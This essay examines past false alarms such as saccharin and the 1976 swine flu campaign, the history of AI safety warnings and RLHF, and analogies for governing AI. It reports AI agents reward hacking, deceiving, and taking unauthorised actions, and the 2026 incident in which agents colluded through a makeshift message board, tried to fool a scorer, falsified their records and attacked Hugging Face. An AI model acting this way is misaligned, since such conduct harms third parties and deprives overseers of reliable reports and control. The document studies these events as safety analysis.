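| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

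Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, carried a warning label in the United States from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, through a process that does not seem to occur in people. American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation for about twenty years, although it proved safe for consumers. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided that the country should plant extra maize because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to return and ruin the harvest. The blight returned but did much less damage. The fourth case is the 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu.

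In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) argues that the researchers called many highly uncertain risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For instance, they took an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared danger from dioxin was real, and treated ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. With such criteria, they could label even a non-existent risk as real, which might explain why they found so few false positives.

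Hansen and Tickner reply that some subjectivity is unavoidable and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They published their verdicts so that others can repeat the work, and remain confident that genuine false positives are rare. They do not answer Cox's examples one by one in the chapter.

Cox's objection weakens the count of 28 real risks more than the count of four false positives. If a risk is unproven, it should be counted as undecided, which doesn't add to the number of proven false alarms. But the count of false positives is low partly because safety is so hard to prove. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans.

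Their definition also leaves out false alarms that harmed people without regulatory action. Regulators never acted on the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, so it does not count as a regulatory false positive. But it was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it led many British parents to refuse the vaccine for their children.

Hansen and Tickner go too far when they conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with neglected dangers. They counted false positives by searching for them, but the neglected dangers they have in mind come largely from an earlier European Environment Agency volume, a collection of cases in which nobody acted on warnings. That volume is hand-picked, as lists of false alarms are, though it supports the opposite conclusion. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

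A sample of past alarms is more useful if its compiler did not choose cases by how they turned out. Mazur studied 31 health alarms from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had identified in the 1970s as public controversies. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book of the same name, 18 proved valid and 13 did not. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* names thalidomide, asbestos and the food additive MSG among Mazur's cases. The review calls a 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner class it as undecided.

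Mazur also looked for signs that people could have used at the time to judge which warnings to believe. Warnings that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Hyped warnings were no more or less likely to be true, which fits Gaskell's finding that coverage does not follow risk. These are only tendencies. Rachel Carson, for example, was writing as a journalist and a citizen when she correctly warned in her 1962 book *Silent Spring* that the pesticide DDT harmed wildlife.

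Neither count is much evidence about speculative alarms. Nearly all the 88 cases concern things people were already eating, breathing or living beside, and two of the four false positives were natural diseases. Scientists could test saccharin by feeding it to rats, but nobody could do a comparable test on a molecular assembler. The AI Impacts survey did look for efforts made far in advance, but it was not designed to measure how often the warnings behind them were right.

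### What the swine flu vaccination cost

The swine flu vaccination program is the clearest example among the four cases of a precaution that injured people. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. As far as scientists knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country and said he would rather "gamble on the side of caution".

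One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The committee's minutes record no real discussion of this. Some experts say that a few members discussed it during a break and decided that distributing the vaccine would take too long once those signs appeared. The epidemic of 1957 supports their concern, because doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began.

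The epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis, six of them fatal, and they suspended the campaign. The disease affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. At those rates, the roughly 40 million people vaccinated would have had 200 to 400 cases, compared with fewer than 40 without the vaccine. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

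Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew, and the alarm itself certainly was. Vaccinating everyone before a second outbreak is harder to defend. By then, British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and only four had developed even minor symptoms. Stockpiling the vaccine instead would have led to more deaths if the epidemic had moved fast, but it would have let officials change their minds. The campaign did leave the country with a nationwide system for tracking disease, which is useful against any epidemic.

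### Why survivors have no record of extinction

Kitson recalls that Turing expected machines to take control and remarks, "We're still here." But Turing allowed up to a thousand years for this, so it is too early to say he was wrong. A deeper problem with counting failed prophecies of extinction is that if one had come true, nobody would be left to add it to the list.

If 100 civilisations each receive ten separate warnings of extinction, and each warning has a 10% chance of coming true, about 35 civilisations will survive. Historians in all 35 will find that all ten warnings were false alarms. If each warning has only a 0.1% chance of coming true, about 99 civilisations will survive, and their historians will find exactly the same record. Survivors will therefore see only false alarms, however dangerous their world was.

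Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can treat their own survival as some evidence of safety. If there were 100 civilisations of each kind, about 74% of the survivors would belong to the safer group, so a survivor who initially thought the two kinds equally likely might reasonably lean towards being in the safer one. Others reply that survivors could not have observed anything except their survival, so they learn nothing from it. Even on the first view, ten failed prophecies of doom are only moderate evidence of safety.

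None of this applies to disasters that leave witnesses, because the record of them can include warnings that came true as well as false ones. Alexander points out that the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS all killed vast numbers of people, and historians have recorded them in detail.

People can also look for evidence that does not depend on their own survival. Physicists did this when they assessed whether a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout space for billions of years. If such collisions could destroy stars, astronomers could see the results, and they have seen none.

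## Did early alarm about AI reduce the danger or speed it up?

Turing, Wiener and Good warned about thinking machines but left no organisation to work on the danger. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the first such organisation, now called MIRI, but its original aim was to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI's history, they assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to *alignment*, the problem of getting a very capable machine to pursue the goals its makers intend.

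Groups have organised to warn about AI for more than twenty years. Some people who heard the warnings founded the companies that now build the most capable systems, and others learned to test those systems for danger.

### Work done before there was anything to test

From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly built communities, including the rationalist movement, which aimed at clearer thinking and gathered on the website LessWrong. In 2013, it shifted its main focus to mathematics.

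Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the best-known case for alarm. He argued that an extremely intelligent machine could have almost any goal, however trivial, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. While it was weak, it would also have a reason to behave well, because people would correct it if it didn't. Good behaviour in a test would therefore not prove that a machine was safe.

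At a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, people building AI met people worried about it. According to the podcast episode *The Scouts*, the two groups had hardly spoken before, and each thought the other crazy or reckless. Elon Musk, who attended, gave $10 million for safety research that month.

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published MIRI's technical agenda at about the same time. Nobody knew how an advanced AI would work, so Soares and Fallenstein looked for mathematics that would apply to any design. They asked how a machine should judge a mathematical claim that it has not had time to prove, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. They also asked why it would let people change its goals, when the change would stop it from achieving its current ones. They called a machine that accepts such changes *corrigible*.

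*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, started from the learning systems that engineers were already building. Its main example was a cleaning robot. A robot rewarded only for cleaning may knock over a vase in its way. It may also cover up a mess if it is rewarded for seeing none, a fault researchers call *reward hacking*.

### How warnings led people to found AI companies

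Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, co-founders of the London company DeepMind, met at a lecture on safety, according to the journalist Sebastian Mallaby in Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. In 2010 they needed money, and few investors took their ambition seriously. Yudkowsky hosted an annual AI conference with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis met Thiel there and won his support, according to LittleSis, a database of powerful people. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) also credits Yudkowsky with connecting them.

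Fear of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, then helped to produce OpenAI. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who ran a Silicon Valley start-up programme, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Musk in an email, later disclosed in a lawsuit, that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI in December. Fear of a German atomic bomb had led the Allies to much the same conclusion, although their rival was a wartime enemy rather than a company.

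Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* recounts that some OpenAI staff later came to believe the company was not taking safety seriously enough, and left to found Anthropic in 2021. Mallaby sees a pattern in which each new company's founders set out to be safer than the last company.

In a February 2023 tweet, reproduced by Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things people can. Altman added that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

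Altman had a motive to tease Yudkowsky, who had accused the industry of endangering everyone, so his claim that Yudkowsky did more to speed up AI than any engineer or investor deserves little weight. But Altman knew why he had started OpenAI, and other accounts support what he wrote about DeepMind. Yudkowsky agrees that the effect was to speed up AI, but unlike Altman, he thinks this was bad. He has written that the launch of OpenAI wrecked humanity's chances of survival.

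In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, argued in March 2026 that people who announced the imminent arrival of world-changing AI gave its makers free publicity and made governments want it. He also thought their forecasts were far too optimistic about the technology, a view that now looks wrong. His point about publicity doesn't depend on that view, because a warning about a machine's power can attract investors and generals. Marcus shows that the warnings and the money going into AI grew together, but he doesn't separate the effect of the warnings from that of products people wanted to buy.

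### Training from human feedback

The most disputed contribution came from safety researchers' own technical work. In 2017, Paul Christiano at OpenAI, with colleagues there and at DeepMind, published a method, later known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), for teaching a machine a goal that nobody can write down as a formula.

A person watches two short clips of the machine's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. If the scores are *A* and *B*, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

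*e*^*A* / (*e*^*A* + *e*^*B*)

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means a chance of about 88%. The machine then practises whatever earns a high score. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

The early experiments also showed a weakness. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The people judging the clips had rewarded the hand for appearing to succeed.

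OpenAI then applied the method to language models, which learn by predicting text and do not naturally follow instructions. In 2022 its researchers found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January.

Two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post that drew a long argument on LessWrong. He thought that training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF. In his view, ChatGPT took off mainly because it was easy to use and people had not noticed how capable language models already were, which they would soon have discovered anyway. He also argued that researchers learn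 more about a method's dangers by building it than by speculating about it, and that the more ambitious safety methods he wanted to try required RLHF.

A critic replied that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was almost the only thing that separated ChatGPT from its predecessors, and guessed that ChatGPT had attracted about $10 billion in extra investment. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically that it seemed commercially useless. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If that guess were right, Bing would be good evidence for the critic's claim.

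The two sides disagreed less once they used numbers. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would have added 2–5%. The critic thought this money was perhaps three to five times more harmful than ordinary AI investment. One estimate in the discussion was that powerful AI would have arrived only one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Multiplying that by five, the top of the critic's range, gives at most 20 weeks. But these were guesses made in early 2023, before anyone could see how hard ChatGPT would push other companies to compete.

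Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either did little good, because someone else would soon have invented RLHF, or sped AI up, because nobody else would have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, can still matter. This is fair, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit.

He has since become much more worried. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports his view that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. The robot hand showed a harmless version of this fault nine years earlier.

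### Which early work was useful later?

Researchers kept some of the early ideas once capable language models arrived, and largely abandoned others.

| Early work | What became of it |
|---|---|
| MIRI's mathematics of ideal reasoning (from 2013) | Companies do not use it to train or test language models |
| Corrigibility (2015) | Researchers test whether models resist shutdown or retraining, but rarely use the original mathematics |
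| Bostrom's point that a machine may behave well only while it is weak (2014) | Researchers check whether models recognise tests and behave differently in them |
| Reward hacking (2016) | Engineers meet it routinely when they train models |
| Training from human feedback (2017) | It became a standard way to turn a language model into an assistant |

The early ideas that lasted described a fault people could look for or a method they could use. MIRI's mathematics mostly concerned machines that reason exactly about an explicit goal, but nobody writes down a language model's goals. Ord had warned in 2014 that it is hard to tell far in advance which work will help.

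MIRI judges its research at least as harshly as its critics do. It began a second, more practical programme in 2017, and by 2020 Soares had written that it had "largely failed". Outsiders cannot easily check his verdict because MIRI kept most of that work private, partly to avoid helping anyone build dangerous AI. But he had little reason to exaggerate the failure, since MIRI still depended on its research. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first. In December, MIRI (2024) said it considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended the most advanced AI research.

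Some people disagreed that research had reached a dead end. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, said publicly that she still thought research was what the institute did best. A reader of the announcement estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists likewise spent decades searching for an ether that did not exist, until Einstein dropped the assumption behind the search. If the reader is right, the failure shows that a few people were stuck, which is weak evidence that the problem is insoluble.

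The movement was probably most useful for the people it trained. Christiano went on to head safety at the US government's main AI agency. Geoffrey Irving, who worked with him on human feedback at OpenAI, became chief scientist of its British counterpart. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, grew out of a research centre Christiano had founded. Alex Turner started out in the rationalist community and wrote his doctoral thesis on machines that seek power, then helped pioneer a way to steer a language model by altering its internal activity. In *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, he tells Shapira that technical alignment research is going better than expected. This fits Ord's guess that recruiting people early was worth much more than solving specific problems early.

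### Safety rules in a competitive industry

Some of these people designed tests based on the old worries. Mint reports that in October 2024 an Anthropic team launched a thousand copies of a model at once and told each to hack into a simulated target. Other tests measured how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic had promised that if such tests showed a model had a dangerous ability, it would not release the model until it had suitable safeguards. Other leading companies soon wrote similar policies. Governments followed with some rules. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

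A company can rewrite its own safety promises. Anthropic had said it would define its fourth level of safeguards before it had a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protection, but without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and that the current version set out which abilities would trigger the fourth level. The safeguards it did apply may still have prevented harm, and the policy gave journalists a promise to check.

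Evaluators themselves doubt how much their tests reveal. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said it is very difficult to ensure results mean much outside the exact test setting. Anka Reuel of Stanford University said evaluation becomes less accurate as researchers move from a single model to groups of agents working together.

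### What the decisions of 2026 suggest

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work after finding that a coming model might pose critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Days earlier Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue at full speed. In late September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

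OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, over safety concerns. The model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and tended to take unauthorised actions (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Early safety researchers had predicted both faults, and people who took their ideas seriously knew to test for them. This is some of the best evidence that the alarm helped. But customers would not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done, so a company unaware of Bostrom's warnings might also have held the model back. And safety tests had not prevented a serious incident in July, when OpenAI agents under evaluation hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

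In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly. These terms were a recent improvement, since as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Both companies disputed parts of that account. The companies also still choose who evaluates them. Even so, an outside group with experienced testers already existed when Anthropic decided to grant this access, and such a group takes years to build.

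Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, thinks that working inside the companies has not done enough. In an October open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he grants that employees have information and resources that outsiders lack, but argues that their efforts are not slowing a dangerous race and that safety sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) gives a similar reason for moving to METR, which is that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

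The people who stay reasonably argue that if everyone who cares about safety resigns, the companies will continue with staff who care less, and nobody may be left to argue for shelving the next Astra. This argument is stronger for someone who can stop a release than for someone whose work mainly makes the product easier to sell.

Bengio's alternative is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. OpenAI was also a nonprofit with a safety mission in 2015. LawZero may avoid OpenAI's path because it has no shareholders and does not aim to lead the race, but its founders' good intentions are weak evidence that it will.

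### Would it have happened anyway?

Investors had reasons to fund AI that were unrelated to the alarm. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto built a neural network that recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals, and within months Google had bought their tiny company. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Thiel was willing to fund DeepMind in 2010 partly because the idea was unfashionable. By late 2012 he thought the field was too expensive and too mainstream for him to invest more. Yudkowsky's introduction therefore mattered most for about two years, after which DeepMind might well have found the money elsewhere.

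OpenAI's history is harder to reconcile with the view that the alarm changed little. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, without any safety motive, and Google had a chatbot by 2021. But OpenAI committed earlier and more heavily to making such models very large, and it released a chatbot to the public while Google hesitated. Without OpenAI, that release could plausibly have come a year or more later, which would be a much larger effect than the few weeks discussed on LessWrong.

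Defenders of the early movement also argue that if worried people had stayed away, companies that cared only about profit would have led the field and done less testing. One participant in *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, another forum debate, argues that market forces would have produced AGI sooner or later, so the only real choice was whether it would come with a warning.

Bengio's history suggests how much later safety work might have begun without early warnings. He writes that he knew the arguments for years and dismissed them because he needed to believe in his research. He changed course only after ChatGPT appeared. In CBS News' *“We're racing towards huge dangers,” AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he says he should have seen the most serious risks earlier. If everyone had waited as he did, serious work might have started around 2023 instead of 2015, with no trained researchers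 and few methods. Some of it would still have started sooner, since engineers run into reward hacking even if no one has warned them about it.

The early warnings also had a delayed effect on politics. MIRI found the public and lawmakers far more receptive after ChatGPT than it had expected. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* describes six members of Congress crowding into a meeting with Soares in the autumn of 2026 to ask how much time was left. The book that Soares and Yudkowsky published in 2025 had persuaded one congressman. The argument already existed, but it took ChatGPT's popularity and a hacking incident to interest people in it.

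Whether the alarm did more good than harm depends on how it changed the time between that awakening and the arrival of truly dangerous systems. Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and dangerous AI comes in 2030, and that without the early alarm the dates would have been 2024 and 2032. The world gets eight years to prepare either way, so the speed-up takes away no preparation time, and the work done from 2015 to 2022 is a bonus. Now suppose that without the alarm fewer companies would have raced one another, and dangerous AI would have come in 2034 instead of 2032. The alarm has then taken away two years in which governments and thousands of researchers would have been paying attention. If Ord was right that early technical research is worth less than a tenth as much as later research, seven years of it by a small group could not make up for that loss, although the people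 it trained might.

Nobody can observe whether companies would have raced to build AI without the early warnings. Google, Meta and several Chinese companies had commercial and national reasons to compete that had nothing to do with Yudkowsky or Bostrom, which suggests they would have. But ChatGPT, the product that made them hurry, came from OpenAI, whose founders had set out to prevent an AI disaster.

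## How far do the past cases apply to AI risk today?

Nobody can rerun history without the early warnings about AI, so people who want to know what to do next compare AI with older technologies. Experts who met in Washington in February 2026 to discuss AI and nuclear risk often compared the two technologies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Others prefer to compare AI with recombinant DNA, electricity or the internet, and tend to reach different conclusions.

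In an argument from analogy, we expect a new case to probably turn out like an old one because the two share certain features. This works only if those features helped to produce the old outcome. In 1974, for example, eminent biologists asked their colleagues to halt some experiments, and everybody obeyed. The biologists' eminence was only part of the reason. Grace lists the cooperation of funding bodies, the size of the field, and fear of lawsuits and new laws among the things that seemed to matter. Eminent AI researchers are now worried about their own field too, but that is not enough reason to expect AI companies to obey a similar request. Most leading AI research takes place in companies that raise their own money, so no public funder can halt it by withholding grants.

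Differences between the cases need the same check. The biologists worked with test tubes and AI researchers work with computers, but this weakens the comparison only if working with test tubes made people more likely to obey.

### May and Neustadt's lists

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the historian Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt, who had advised American presidents, turned this kind of check into a routine for officials. Officials first separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume. When a past case comes to mind, they list its similarities to and differences from the present before drawing any lesson. They still have to work out what to do, but the lists may keep them from basing the decision on a vivid memory alone.

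The 1976 swine flu campaign was one of their examples. Officials kept thinking of the 1918 epidemic, but one difference was that doctors in 1976 had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that killed many people in 1918.

May and Neustadt also recommended that anyone who relies on a presumption say in advance which new facts would make them give it up. They named this question after Russell Alexander, a member of the government's vaccine committee who had wanted to know what evidence should make officials change course.

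### Overpopulation on Mars

Such lists would have helped with a well-known comparison in the AI debate. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell answered in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

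In 2015 both of Ng's problems seemed far away, but distance is only one reason why working on overpopulation on Mars would be silly. A colony would also fill up slowly, everyone would see it happening, and the colonists could stop inviting more people. By making the comparison, Ng assumed that trouble with AI would be just as slow, visible and easy to correct, which was the point in dispute. In his version, Russell assumed that the travellers would discover their mistake too late. He also pointed out that people were already spending heavily on making AI more capable, whereas nobody was moving billions of people to Mars.

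In 2015, Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He had a point that people could not yet do much about the problem. MIRI's early mathematics, for example, turned out to be of little use. But the work was needed sooner than he expected, and AI companies now employ whole teams to do it.

### Why several comparisons are better than one

A comparison can influence policy before anyone has checked it. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, reviews comparisons for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*. He sorts 55 of them into five groups, according to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025). The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives two of his examples, AI as a "critical strategic asset" and AI as a "generally enabling technology". Neither is strictly wrong, but an official who sees AI as a strategic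 asset will want to keep it from rivals, while one who sees it as an enabling technology will want more firms to adopt it.

RAND's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) tries to work out when AI is comparable to nuclear technology, the internet, encryption or genetic engineering. If dangerous AI takes great resources to build and depends on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, it may suit an international system like the one for nuclear technology. If it is dangerous but easy to obtain, the rules for genetic engineering are a better model. If the risks are minimal, governments can treat AI as they treated the internet.

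This replaces an argument about history with questions people can investigate, such as how much a dangerous system costs to build. That cost may change, though. A system that needs a vast data centre today may run on much cheaper equipment in a few years, and the nuclear model would then no longer apply.

Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, complain that commentators usually compare AI with either the Manhattan Project or Asilomar. They recommend using several cases because none is a perfect match, and they add forensic technology to the usual two. The polygraph did harm because people trusted it to work better than it did, a danger that someone who compared AI only with the atomic bomb would probably overlook. American courts mostly kept polygraph evidence out, but by 1983 employers were giving more than a million tests a year, according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices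 We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that a comparison can be useful even if the two technologies differ greatly. Many writers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors track nuclear material. Critics reply that software is much harder to track than uranium. That objection helped turn attention to the advanced chips AI needs, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. But chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and nothing in nuclear history resembles the release of a trained model that anyone can copy.

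Hatz's defence supports using history as a source of ideas, but not as a basis for predictions. The nuclear agency's work may offer a way to inspect data centres, but its record can't show that those inspections would succeed unless the conditions that helped the agency are also present for AI.

### AI on Berger's six features in 2015 and 2026

Grace used Berger's six features in 2015 to compare AI safety work with Asilomar. Repeating the comparison now can show what has changed, and two newer sources help with the later ratings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 AI experts rated the probability and severity of 24 risks. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, she expects that in the early 2030s AI will outperform the best human experts at any task they can do remotely on a computer.

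In the table, "high" means that the feature makes an early effort look unpromising.

| Feature | AI in 2015 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the danger | High. Grace mentions government by non-humans, for which nobody had ready-made policies | Mixed. Agents that break into computers resemble human hackers, but losing control of a superhuman system would be unprecedented |
| Lack of concern among leading scientists | Fairly high. AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk | Low. Bengio and senior safety researchers warn publicly, though experts still disagree |
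| Complexity of the prediction | High. The arguments were speculative and ranged over many subjects | Fairly high. Researchers can observe cheating and deception, but still have to argue their way from there to catastrophe |
| Specificity of the response | Mixed. Basic research on decisions might be useful anyway, but methods for containing an AI would not | Mixed, but lower. Secure test environments and monitoring also protect against hackers and ordinary faults |
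| Lack of feedback | High. Grace found no strong example of a measure that would show whether the work was helping | Low for existing systems, high for much more capable ones |
| Long lead time | High. Most efforts were aimed at dangers 15 or more years away | Much lower, but uncertain. Cotra's date is less than ten years off, while Ord's range is far wider |

These ratings are rough judgements. Scientific concern is especially hard to rate, since an expert can take part in a study of risks without being worried about them. But feedback and lead time, which mattered most in AI Impacts' survey, have clearly changed a great deal. AI safety in 2015 was a long shot like Szilard's effort, but it now looks more like the ordinary cases in that survey, in which people learned as they went.

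Both changes happened because capable AI now exists and researchers can experiment on it. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thinks the situation has completely reversed. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* describes earlier safety work as frustrating and short of feedback, and says he now has a list of 39 concrete projects. Collingridge would have pointed out a drawback, since the evidence has arrived together with large companies, eager customers and rival governments.

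### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how good this feedback can be and how easily people can miss it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some of the exercises were mistakenly impossible because the flaw did not let anyone in.

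Many agents with impossible exercises looked for a way to cheat. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of other agents there. On 8 July one agent started a message board by creating folders in the store. Within hours, agents using the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to share more than 70,000 messages and files.

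The agents then wrongly came to believe that the automatic scorer would read a record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others, who tried to swap the target programs, fool the scorer or falsify their own records. Some agents risked failing their own exercises so that the group could learn how the scorer worked. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly for the same reason, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. In about 7% of the records the investigators checked, an agent had made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another.

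In 2015, safety researchers could only argue about whether machines would do such things. Now they could read the agents' reasoning and use it to correct a natural first guess. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relays that guess, OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions. A company that believed this might have secured the answers and left the scorer exposed.

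OpenAI nearly failed to learn from the incident because it did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside investigators spent six days at the company and focused on a single week of activity. They had about 1,300 very long records to study, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers examine the worst ones. Aviation investigators already work roughly this way, and the record of near misses would be useful even if no AI ever tried to take over.

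The incident is strong evidence that some mid-2026 models would break rules together to get a good score, but much weaker evidence that they would fight the people in charge of them. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But a falsified record can mislead human readers even if the agent wasn't thinking about them.

### Which way do the differences cut?

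AI agents can plan, so a barrier that holds at first may fail once they start looking for a way around it. Chlorine gas and the bacteria discussed at Asilomar could not do this. AI is therefore harder to contain than the biological cases suggest, and computer security is a better guide because its defenders are used to opponents who adapt. Agents often plan in words that people can read, which partly offsets this difficulty, but that advantage will disappear if they learn to falsify the words.

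Unlike uranium, AI also helps to build its successors. In 1965, Good described where this might lead, but no historical case has tested his idea. If AI speeds up AI research, the lead time may shrink while people are still preparing, and what they learn from one model may soon be out of date. Faster research could also help the defenders. Cotra wants society to have a plan for redirecting AI labour towards the problems AI creates, and AI has already found a weakness in a proposed cryptographic scheme before anyone relied on it. But checking an AI's claim that its successor is safe would be much harder than checking an attack on a cryptographic scheme.

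Commercial pressure makes the successful halts look less relevant to AI. In 1899 no army had gas shells to give up, and nobody sells mirror bacteria today, but AI companies would lose enormous sums if they stopped development. Many of the works Hatz reviewed contrast private companies' leading role in AI with governments' control of early nuclear technology. However, if only a few companies can afford to build the most capable systems, governments have fewer places to watch than if thousands of small laboratories could.

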